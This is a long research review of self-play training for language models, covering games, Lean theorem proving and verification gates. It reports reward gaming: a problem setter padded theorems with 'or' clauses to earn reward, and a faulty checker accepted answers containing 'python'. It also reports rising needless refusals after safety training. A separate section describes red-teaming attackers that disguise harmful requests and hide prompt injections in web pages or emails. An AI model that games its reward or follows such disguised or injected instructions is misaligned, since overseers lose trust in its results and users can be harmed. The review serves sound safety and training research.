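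"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof uses players that signal their identity with their early moves and then win or lose on purpose. Nobody plays like that, so the length of the cycle is weak evidence of how often training goes in circles in practice. Better evidence comes from the paper's experiments, which simulated training with pools of different sizes, using about 1,000 computer players for each of several real games. Training went in circles with small pools, but led to the strongest player in almost every game when the pool was above a critical size. No pool was large enough to prevent circling in an artificial game made entirely of cycles.

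*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in records of human games, with most cycles among mid-level players. Nobody can compute the width of a layer in a large game without searching the entire game, so designers can't use the theory to work out how big a pool they need.

### Three small games and a wider gain

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models against only their latest copy. The model played both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a negotiation over resources that the two sides value differently. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw at the end of each game. Training ran for 400 steps with 128 samples each.

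Each role needed its own baseline, the average reward for that role, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward for each game. If the first player wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player but 1.2 for the second, who had the harder job. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

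Near the start of training, the model won 52.3% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier, and near the end it won 50.9%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the games stayed challenging as the model improved. But the win rates would look much the same if the model were cycling through strategies without getting better overall, so results outside the training games are better evidence of improvement. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the middle column shows models trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

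| Model | Original | Imitation of games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat both imitation, every time, and training against fixed opponents. A model trained against an opponent making random moves collapsed. One trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it learned to exploit that opponent. These comparisons make it unlikely that the gains came only from learning the rules or the answer format.

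The gain depended heavily on the starting model. The three base models, which had no instruction training, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Longer training brought diminishing returns.

### Attackers and defenders

In safety training contests, one side writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers and the other learns to refuse them, so the contest directly trains the skill developers want. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles.

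The attacker receives a plain request and disguises it. Half of the 26,000 requests are harmful, and the other half are harmless but the attacker makes them look suspicious. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer. It also loses points for refusing a harmless request, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. Both sides reason privately before they write. No fixed rule can decide whether an answer is harmful, so a separate safety classifier judges this contest.

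The table shows results on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied the plain requests for training. The last model is a version of Llama whose safety training others had removed.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
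| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 21.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 19.4% |

Harmful answers fell sharply, but the models needlessly refused a few more requests, or many more in the last case. On XSTest, a different set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the first four models refused slightly less often than before. Private reasoning seems to matter for some models, since a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained without it refused 47.2% of the disguised harmless requests.

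To test whether the contest was necessary, Liu and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-weight defender on a fixed set of attacks. It gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the disguised requests, compared with 37.2% after self-play, though it refused only 1.2% of the harmless ones. The training for both versions included ordinary conversation examples. Without these, self-play made the model even safer but cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.9% to 21.0%.

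The training also helped against automated attack methods it had not included. For the same model, the success rate of one method that refines a single message fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

The paper includes a proof that at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender answers every possible request safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. If any request led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would send it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But "safely" means safe according to the judge, and the trained models are clearly a long way from equilibrium.

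Cycling and narrow play are practical problems in this work too. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on one tactic, whereas with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, alternated between training an attacker and a separate defender, a setup they compare to a GAN. Their defenders were competitive on safety and kept their general ability, but the attacks still became less varied during training, and two published remedies did not fix this.

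OpenAI ran the largest contest of this kind, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained an attacker against a pool of defenders to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses pushed it to probe each weakness.

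The team also checked directly for cycling by testing attackers from different stages of a run against defenders from different stages. If training had cycled, later attackers would have lost their advantage over some earlier defenders, but they did better against nearly all of them. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were also more robust than those trained against a frozen one.

OpenAI then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. In one exercise outside the training data, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. On tests built from the attacker's strongest attacks and from unfamiliar types of task, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

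### How much carries over from games

Unlike training a defender, training a language model to play noughts and crosses isn't useful in itself, so the value of SPIRAL's approach depends on whether what the model learns transfers to other tasks. It may not, because a reward for winning also reinforces tricks that work in only one game. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of learning that a king beats a queen, and proposes reinforcing mainly the games in which the model's reasoning would also be useful elsewhere.

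*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test so far. The team had language models write 26 new zero-sum games, with fixed code handling rewards and hidden information. A second model reimplemented each game from its description, and the team rejected any game whose two versions produced different outcomes. Adding SPIRAL's three games brought the total to 29 families of games.

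In training, a model first imitated Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then played against a copy of itself. For comparison, other models learned from an equal amount of text in which Qwen3-32B solved ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows average accuracy on 13 tests, none of them games.

| Model | Original | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, games | Games, then self-play |
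|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Training on games worked better than training on ordinary problems for three of the four models, even though the ordinary problems included a large share of competition mathematics. But most of the gain came from the teacher, a larger model. When Li and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning from the training data and kept only its moves, the smallest model fell to 28.8%, far below where it started. The student had evidently learned from the teacher's reasoning rather than its moves.

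Self-play itself added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Even these gains depended on a new method for computing the baselines, since two of the four models got slightly worse with SPIRAL's method. The smallest model improved mostly in logical deduction, where it gained 6.5 points and the test questions most resemble the games.

Self-play added about one point in Adversarial Taboo after imitation, and a similar one to two points in SPIRAL for models with earlier instruction or reasoning training. SPIRAL's other models gained 8 to 10.5 points. This is probably because base models can already reason better than they usually do, and games are one of several ways to bring this out. Learning from a good teacher is another, and it leaves less for self-play to add. If so, the large gains mostly happen once. All of these models had 4 to 13 billion weights, so larger ones might behave differently.

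A wider variety of games may increase the transfer. With the number of recorded games held constant, Li and colleagues raised the smallest model's average from 59.1% to 63.5% by increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23. Using all 29 families, they found almost no benefit from more than about 1,000 recorded games. Both results come from the imitation stage, so it remains untested whether self-play also transfers better with more kinds of game.

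## Outside checks and filters that prevent collapse

The rules of a game determine who won, but a loop that writes its own tasks has no such rules, so its designers need another way to keep its answers accurate. They can run a program, check a formal proof, take answers from a document the solver cannot see, or supply human examples. None of these guarantees a correct answer. Where the check applies also matters, because a check can determine the reward for an answer or which tasks enter training.

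### Running a program

Running a program shows whether a model predicted its output correctly, as in Absolute Zero, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input. If the model's task is to write the program, running it only shows how it behaves on the tested inputs.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how weak tests affect training. One version of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model was rewarded for passing the usual tests, about three per task, and another for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. With the usual tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger set, and an audit found that about 48% of these were actually wrong. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions finished only 0.2 points apart on new tasks.

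The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and they didn't become more common during training. The model therefore doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests, although a larger model, or one trained for more than 400 steps, might.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones, which give it no trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the type of error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment they describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and the model still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards.

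### Checking a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A proof that passes this check establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the problem its writer meant to express.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them mechanically, including false theorems and theorems that hold only because their assumptions contradict each other. The formal version of one textbook exercise omitted the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions, under which subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

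Careful human review misses some of these errors. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had already reviewed. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compared ways of catching a formal statement whose meaning differs from its source. Checking in Lean that the statement was well formed caught 41% of the faulty versions, and using a language model as a judge caught 63%. Their own method, which tests what a statement implies and what implies it, caught 90% and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful versions.

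A setter that writes its problems directly in Lean avoids this difficulty because it has no informal problem to match, but it can still write trivial theorems. The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug that made older versions of Lean report success for at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, although the kernel had not checked them in the ordinary way.

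### Hidden documents

Most subjects have neither programs to run nor formal proofs to check. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, took answers from written documents instead. As the setter, their model reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As the solver, the same model gets only the question and attempts it eight times. If p is the pass rate, the setter's reward is

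exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The setter earns 1 when four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.82 when two do and 0.37 when only one does.

The questions became harder during training. From a passage about the solar system, the setter at first generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage gave. Later, it used the same passage to generate a question about the distance between an alien planet and its star, given a moon that just covers the star in an eclipse. Answering this question requires comparing ratios of size and distance.

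The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The team reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero for the comparison.

| Starting model | Original | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

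In a separate comparison, the first model scored 43.9% when trained with the documents and 40.7% when trained without them. These figures need some caution because nearly half of SPICE's 44 individual test scores match those of the original model or a comparison method to one decimal place, which would be a surprising coincidence.

The documents also provide a weaker guarantee than a program does. Liu and colleagues count a question as valid if it has the right format and the system can read it. Nothing in the loop checks that the document is true or that the stated answer follows from it. The setter is instructed to test its own question, but that check depends on the model.

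### Human examples

Human-written examples can show a model that writes tasks what people ask about, though they can't be used to grade new answers. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write sets of 1,000 requests, with and without examples from a pool of 175 instructions. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The pool scored 20.0. Without examples, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, while the most effective method of using the pool scored 29.1.

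A setter also copies the structure and biases of the examples it receives. Yu and colleagues warn that each round can strengthen whatever the pool over-represents. This shift may not appear in test scores at first.

Models can learn some things without human examples. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) starts with models that have random weights. A setter writes programs that output sequences of bytes, and a learner practises predicting the next byte. As the researchers used more computing power, the learner steadily improved at predicting natural data it had never trained on. The programs supply the material to learn from, so the loop needs no separate check that an answer is right.

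### Separating the gate from the reward

A training loop can use an outside check both as part of the reward, which determines how training responds to an answer, and as a data gate, which determines whether a task enters the training pool. Earlier attempts to prevent collapse had mostly adjusted the reward. *Survive or Collapse*, published in May 2026, varied the reward and the data gate separately.

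The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles, on Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output. With the gate on, the system ran each program twice and admitted the task only if both runs finished with the same output. With the gate off, every readable task entered the pool, including those with broken programs.

The solver received either a grounded reward for matching Python's output or a self-consistency reward equal to the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The setter's reward was one minus the solver's pass rate, which was measured against Python's output in the grounded version and against the setter's own claimed output in the ungrounded version.

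The researchers repeated the experiments on a simplified version of the Python task, using a small language of 15 operations on two whole numbers. Every valid program in this language gives exactly one whole number. The language was new to the model, so habits from pretraining could not explain the results. The table gives final accuracy for the seven combinations they ran, out of eight possible.

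| Setter's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Simplified language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
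| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every gated run improved greatly on Python, even when neither reward used Python's output. Every ungated run fell almost to zero, including the one in which both rewards used that output. The gated runs also improved on two related tasks, finding a program's input and writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both.

The ungated Python runs collapsed despite a grounded reward because many of the tasks had no stable answer. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. The solver can understand such a program perfectly and still fail to match the recorded output. As these programs filled the pool, the reward stopped providing useful information.

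### How agreement replaces accuracy

The self-consistency reward fails in a different way. In the earlier example, a program adds the digits in "a1b22", and the right answer is 5. Suppose six of 16 attempts give 5 and the other ten give 23.

Each right answer then gets a reward of 6/16, or 0.375, and each wrong one gets 10/16, or 0.625. GRPO compares these rewards with the group's average of 0.531, which gives the right answers an advantage of −1.29 and the wrong ones an advantage of 0.77. Training therefore makes the wrong answer, 23, more likely. A grounded reward would reverse the signs.

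Suppose this continues until all 16 attempts give 23. Each earns a reward of 16/16, or 1, the same as if all 16 gave 5. All the advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the solver back towards the right answer, and its reward stays at 1 even though its accuracy is 0. In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the difference between reward and accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

The gate doesn't correct the solver's answers, so a task that passes it can go wrong in the same way. But on a clear task, different mistakes often lead to different answers. If four of sixteen attempts give the right answer, 5, and the other twelve each give a different wrong answer, each right answer earns 0.25 and each wrong one 0.0625. Training then favours the right answer even though the solver is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a similar effect in majority-vote training, where 37% of the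 majority answers were right at the start but 92% of the rewards were correct.

This helps explain why the gated runs could learn from agreement alone. A broken or unpredictable program has no right answer for the model's attempts to agree on, so the easiest way to make them agree is to give the same stock reply each time. Because the same weights handle every task, the model can start giving stock replies on clear tasks too.

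With the gate off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, the Python run in *Survive or Collapse* collapsed faster when the setter's reward was grounded. The paper calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. The result seems to contradict the idea that access to the truth protects a loop. According to the paper, a setter with access to the truth concentrates on clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. The solver's reward never uses the correct answers, even though the setter has access to them.

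That explanation is only partly convincing, because the gated runs also used clean tasks and did not collapse. Alternatively, the grounded setter may have had a stronger incentive to write unpredictable programs. Both setters get the most reward when the solver fails. The ungrounded setter can make the solver fail by giving a false output for an ordinary program, but the grounded setter needs a program whose real output the solver can't predict. The paradox may also be specific to Python, since on the simplified language the run with the grounded setter finished at 0.38 and the run with the ungrounded setter finished at 0.18.

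### Letting some bad tasks through

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tested a gate that let through a fixed share of the tasks it should have rejected. They ran this test with the ungrounded setter and the self-consistency reward.

| Share of failing tasks admitted | Accuracy on new Python tasks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

At a leak rate of 5%, accuracy on new tasks had barely changed, but the gap between reward and accuracy during training had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks then collapsed between leak rates of 20% and 40%. A broader average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level at 40% and fell below it only at 70%.

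The share of bad tasks in the training pool can differ from these percentages. If 80% of the setter's programs fail the check, a leak rate of 5% makes about 17% of the admitted tasks bad, and a rate of 40% makes about 62% bad. A setter that writes more broken programs can therefore raise the share of bad tasks even if the leak rate stays the same.

The 5% threshold is also uncertain. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let 5% of failing tasks through. Accuracy fell to 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. Yet the run that let 5% through from the beginning lost almost no accuracy. Results may vary considerably between runs, so a small leak is not necessarily safe.

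Theory for fixed sets of tasks predicts that learning can continue despite random errors in the check, as long as the check is better than chance. A gate that admitted all good tasks and 40% of bad ones met that condition, but the self-play loop still collapsed. The researchers argue that self-play amplifies the errors because bad tasks affect what the setter writes next as well as what the solver learns. The comparison is loose, however, because the theory concerns errors in a correctness reward, and this solver had no such reward.

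### How far the result extends

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The first claim held in every combination tested, but the second failed on the simplified language. Solvers there with a grounded reward and no gate finished at 0.50 and 0.58, from a base of 0.53. They learned little, but they didn't collapse, because the language itself rules out ambiguous answers. A supply of tasks with definite answers seems to be what protects the loop, whether a filter or the environment provides it.

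Even that may not be enough in a longer run. Shafayat and colleagues trained on existing mathematics problems, which normally have definite answers, and still saw majority-vote training collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained on a large body of problems with rewards based on the model's own answers or confidence. Training eventually collapsed with every such reward, by about 1,000 steps in the most stable settings. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* lasted at most 700 steps and covered only two short-answer tasks and one 4-billion-parameter model. A gate could therefore be delaying a collapse that a self-consistency reward would cause anyway.

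A filter's usefulness also depends on how accurate its verifier is. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Using its verdicts as a hard filter made training worse, but using them to weight votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons. When the verifier is weak, a strict filter can discard too much good material.

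A mostly programmatic paper by Yu and colleagues from November 2026 supports the emphasis on data with a few small experiments. In one, two mathematics models trained repeatedly on questions labelled with their own answers. By the third round, a 1.5-billion-weight model had improved from 37.1% to 40.3% and a 7-billion-weight model from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds brought little gain or a slight loss, which Yu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the labels. They did not compare training with and without a gate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filter would have prevented the stall.

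For open-ended writing, a filter would probably have to rely on a model judge. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them with length, formatting or tone. Even with written criteria, GPT-5.1 judged only 75% of them correctly, up from 54% without the criteria.

A task with a reliable check can still be useless for training. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a model practised repairing software faults that self-play had generated, making four attempts at each. Most tasks gave no training signal because the attempts all succeeded or all failed, and the useful tasks came from a few original software issues. Some of the failed tasks became useful for later training when a stronger teacher model supplied verified repairs, which gave the student the successful examples it lacked.

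Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has established how little outside grounding is enough, but a small amount can help considerably. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model chooses an answer by majority vote across its attempts, and Lean checks it. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer earn the reward. If Lean's check is inconclusive, the method discards the vote and uses a substitute reward that averages zero. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on the true answers across three models, with average scores such as 35.40 against 35.56. In another study they describe, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

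## Why long runs level off

In practice, improvement slows or ends even in loops that pair a problem setter with a proof checker such as Lean, for no obvious reason. The checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, and the setter can keep writing harder theorems as the solver improves. Unreliable majority votes could explain R-Zero's decline, but loops that run their answers as code level off too. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 8 billion weights one hard programming problem at a time and had it write and solve related practice problems, with Python supplying the answers. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 training steps, and performance then stayed roughly flat.

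In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (April 2026) asked how many of a fixed set of 3,323 Lean theorems a self-play loop could prove if it ran for a very long time. They found two causes of the plateau. The setter learns to earn its reward with contorted problems, and the solver's answers lose variety. Experiments with ordinary mathematics questions point to a third cause, that the tasks become near-copies of one another.

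### How a setter games its reward

In the simplest version of the loop, the setter receives a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes an easier, related one. The solver attempts the new theorem eight times, and Lean checks each attempt. As in Absolute Zero, the setter's reward is one minus the pass rate if any attempt succeeds, but here the setter gets no reward for the easiest 30% of problems in the batch.

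This reward depends on how often the solver fails, not on why. A theorem can be hard because it needs a new idea or because its statement is cluttered, and cluttered statements are easier to write. Suppose the solver can always prove that n² + n is even, so the setter gets no reward for that theorem. The setter can put it inside a longer statement: "n³ = 5, or n² + n is even, or n + 7 is prime". The new statement is still true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part, but the solver now has to work out which part to prove. If the clutter makes seven of eight attempts fail, the setter's reward rises to 0.875, though the theorem contains no new mathematics.

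The setter in Bailey and colleagues' experiment learned much the same trick. After about 4 million generations (outputs written by the model), it began to produce far more problems that the solver could sometimes prove. Over 80% of its problems eventually ended in "or" statements, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more to practise on than in a run with more ordinary problems, but it proved fewer of the original theorems.

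Freezing the setter prevents this, since a setter that never trains cannot learn to game anything. Bailey and colleagues found that a frozen setter worked better than no setter, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter wrote, which left fewer useful problems to practice on. They also trained a setter without showing it any unproved theorems. It wrote many difficult problems, but the solver ended up no better than one trained by reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone.

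The setter therefore has to learn, and it needs a target. *GASP* (2026) also starts from the premise that a hard problem isn't necessarily informative. It gives the setter a target in programming by tying it to real "goalpost" questions that the model finds very hard.

### Adding a guide

Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the guide, which scores the setter's problems while Lean checks the proofs. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that its developers had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round has four steps.

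1. For each theorem that remains unproved, the setter writes one simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every original theorem and every new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide rates each new theorem from 0 to 5 for its usefulness in proving the original, from 0 to 4 for the complexity of its conclusion, and 0 or 1 for redundant assumptions.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The setter trains on its own reward, which is the difficulty score (one minus the pass rate) multiplied by the guide's score.

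The guide's score is

usefulness + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A conclusion rated 3 or 4 for complexity automatically scores zero. Suppose a new theorem has a usefulness of 4, the simplest possible conclusion and no redundant assumptions. Its guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and if the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the setter earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 before the system rescales the batch. A tangled "or" statement that the solver proves once in eight attempts earns 0.875 × 0 = 0. Because the two scores are multiplied, no amount of difficulty can make up for a zero from the guide.

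With the guide, the setter's problems stayed close to the original theorems in length and form. For one target, a theorem about the sides of a triangle, the guided setter wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural first case in a proof. The unguided setter wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives for the same target.

The main run of Self-Guided Self-Play generated over 6 billion tokens. Within 80 rounds, it had proved more theorems than the best reinforcement learning method was ever projected to prove, and its own projected ceiling was 7% higher. Self-Guided Self-Play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that reinforcement learning alone had failed to prove in 4 million generations. Dong and Ma's earlier Lean system, described in *STP* (2025), generated 51.3 billion tokens and proved 28.5% of a different collection of theorems, where the previous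 best was 13.1%. When Bailey and colleagues ran that system on their own theorems, Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about 1 million generations.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight solver had also proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times its size, could prove in four attempts. The comparison favors the solver, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. A theorem counted as solved if any of those attempts succeeded. The count includes only theorems from the training set, so it does not show how well the solver would do on others. The share of training theorems it could prove in eight fresh attempts rose steadily, so the solver did improve on this set.

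Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 theorems the solver proved. As the solver got closer to proving one of them, it got better at solving the practice problems written for that theorem. This is consistent with the practice problems serving as stepping stones, but a solver improving for any other reason would also get better at both the practice problems and the theorems.

Despite its name, the method also depended on other models and on people. Two other provers helped to filter the theorems, and GPT-5 mini removed those it classified as unprovable. The guide at first returned its ratings in a usable format only 54.7% of the time, so the team fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. During a long trial run, the team read the setter's problems, identified flaws and instructed the guide to mark them down. The final instructions explicitly penalise conclusions made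 of many unrelated "or" clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can enforce such a rule over a long run. It is weaker evidence that a model would detect a new kind of degenerate problem unprompted, and the guide does not train during self-play, so it cannot adapt if the setter starts producing one.

The experiment also does not show that one model can play every role, because the setter and solver started as copies of the same model but were trained separately. Bailey and colleagues expect that shared weights would work but did not try them. Yoshiyama and colleagues trained a single set of weights for both roles and found that training for one conflicted with training for the other. They switched to one frozen model with a small set of added trainable weights for each role, which takes little more memory than a single model.

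### What the fitted ceiling means

To estimate where each run was heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of generations so far, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. C_mid is the value of C at which the solver has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. A is the ceiling, the share that the curve approaches as C grows.

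Suppose R₀ is 45%, A is 67%, C_mid is 1 million and B is 1. The curve then gives these values:

| Generations | Share of theorems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.0% |
| 10 million | 65.0% |
| 100 million | 66.8% |
| 1 billion | 67.0% |

The first tenfold increase in computation adds 9 points, the next adds 1.8 and the third adds 0.2. A run can therefore be very close to its ceiling long before it stops improving.

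The fitted ceiling was 67.1% for Self-Guided Self-Play and 65.5% for the version without a guide. Both figures are extrapolations, and the formula has a ceiling built in, so it would produce one even for a run that would keep improving slowly forever. Bailey and colleagues tested the fit by refitting it to random halves of the data, which changed the ceiling by about 1.1%, and by removing the last 30% of the data, which lowered it by 1.6%. They advise caution about differences smaller than 1.1%. Neither test measures how much the ceiling would change in a repeat of the whole training run.

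The guide's advantage of 1.6 points is only slightly larger than that margin. Most of the gain over reinforcement learning remained without the guide, so it must have come from writing practice problems for particular unproved theorems. Contorted problems therefore look like a smaller cause of the plateau than the paper's argument suggests. However, the setter degenerated only after 4 million generations, when much of the run was over. A longer run might have shown a larger difference, and a curve fitted mostly to data from before the setter degenerated could overestimate the ceiling without the guide.

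Even with the guide, the projected ceiling leaves about a third of the theorems unproved. Some of these may be impossible, because the theorems were translated into Lean automatically and the filters removed only those that another prover could disprove or that GPT-5 mini labeled unsolvable. The rest are presumably beyond this combination of model, reward and training method. Changing the method raised the ceiling, so the ceiling depends on the training setup and is not a theoretical limit on closed loops. By itself, it provides little evidence about takeoff.

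The model's initial ability also matters. Yoshiyama and colleagues divided their programming problems by how often the model solved them before training. Across the whole set, self-play raised the share of correct answers by 35 percentage points when there was no check to filter the final answers. But on problems that the model had solved less than 10% of the time, the gain was close to zero. The setter apparently could not write practice problems that led all the way up to problems this hard. Self-Guided Self-Play did make some progress on theorems that reinforcement learning had failed to prove, perhaps because it trained on thousands of theorems together and a technique learned on one could help with another.

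### When the solver's answers lose variety

During reinforcement learning, a model gradually concentrates on a few ways of answering. Researchers measure the remaining variety as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Some loss of entropy is normal in learning, but losing too much in a self-play loop also leaves the setter with less information.

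Suppose the solver has a 30% chance of proving each of 100 theorems, and its eight attempts at a theorem are independent. It will both succeed and fail at least once on about 94 of the theorems, and the setter can learn from the differences between their pass rates. Now suppose the solver has lost its variety and writes the same proof eight times. It might still prove 30 theorems, but its pass rate is 100% on those and zero on the other 70. The setter gets no reward in either case, so its rewards no longer distinguish promising problems from hopeless ones.

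Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The solver's entropy fell quickly, pass rates clustered at zero and one, and the setter stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a setter. When the solver instead trained only on correct proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time, entropy stayed stable and the setter kept improving. The setter's new problems seem to have helped too, because entropy slowly declined under the same rule without a setter.

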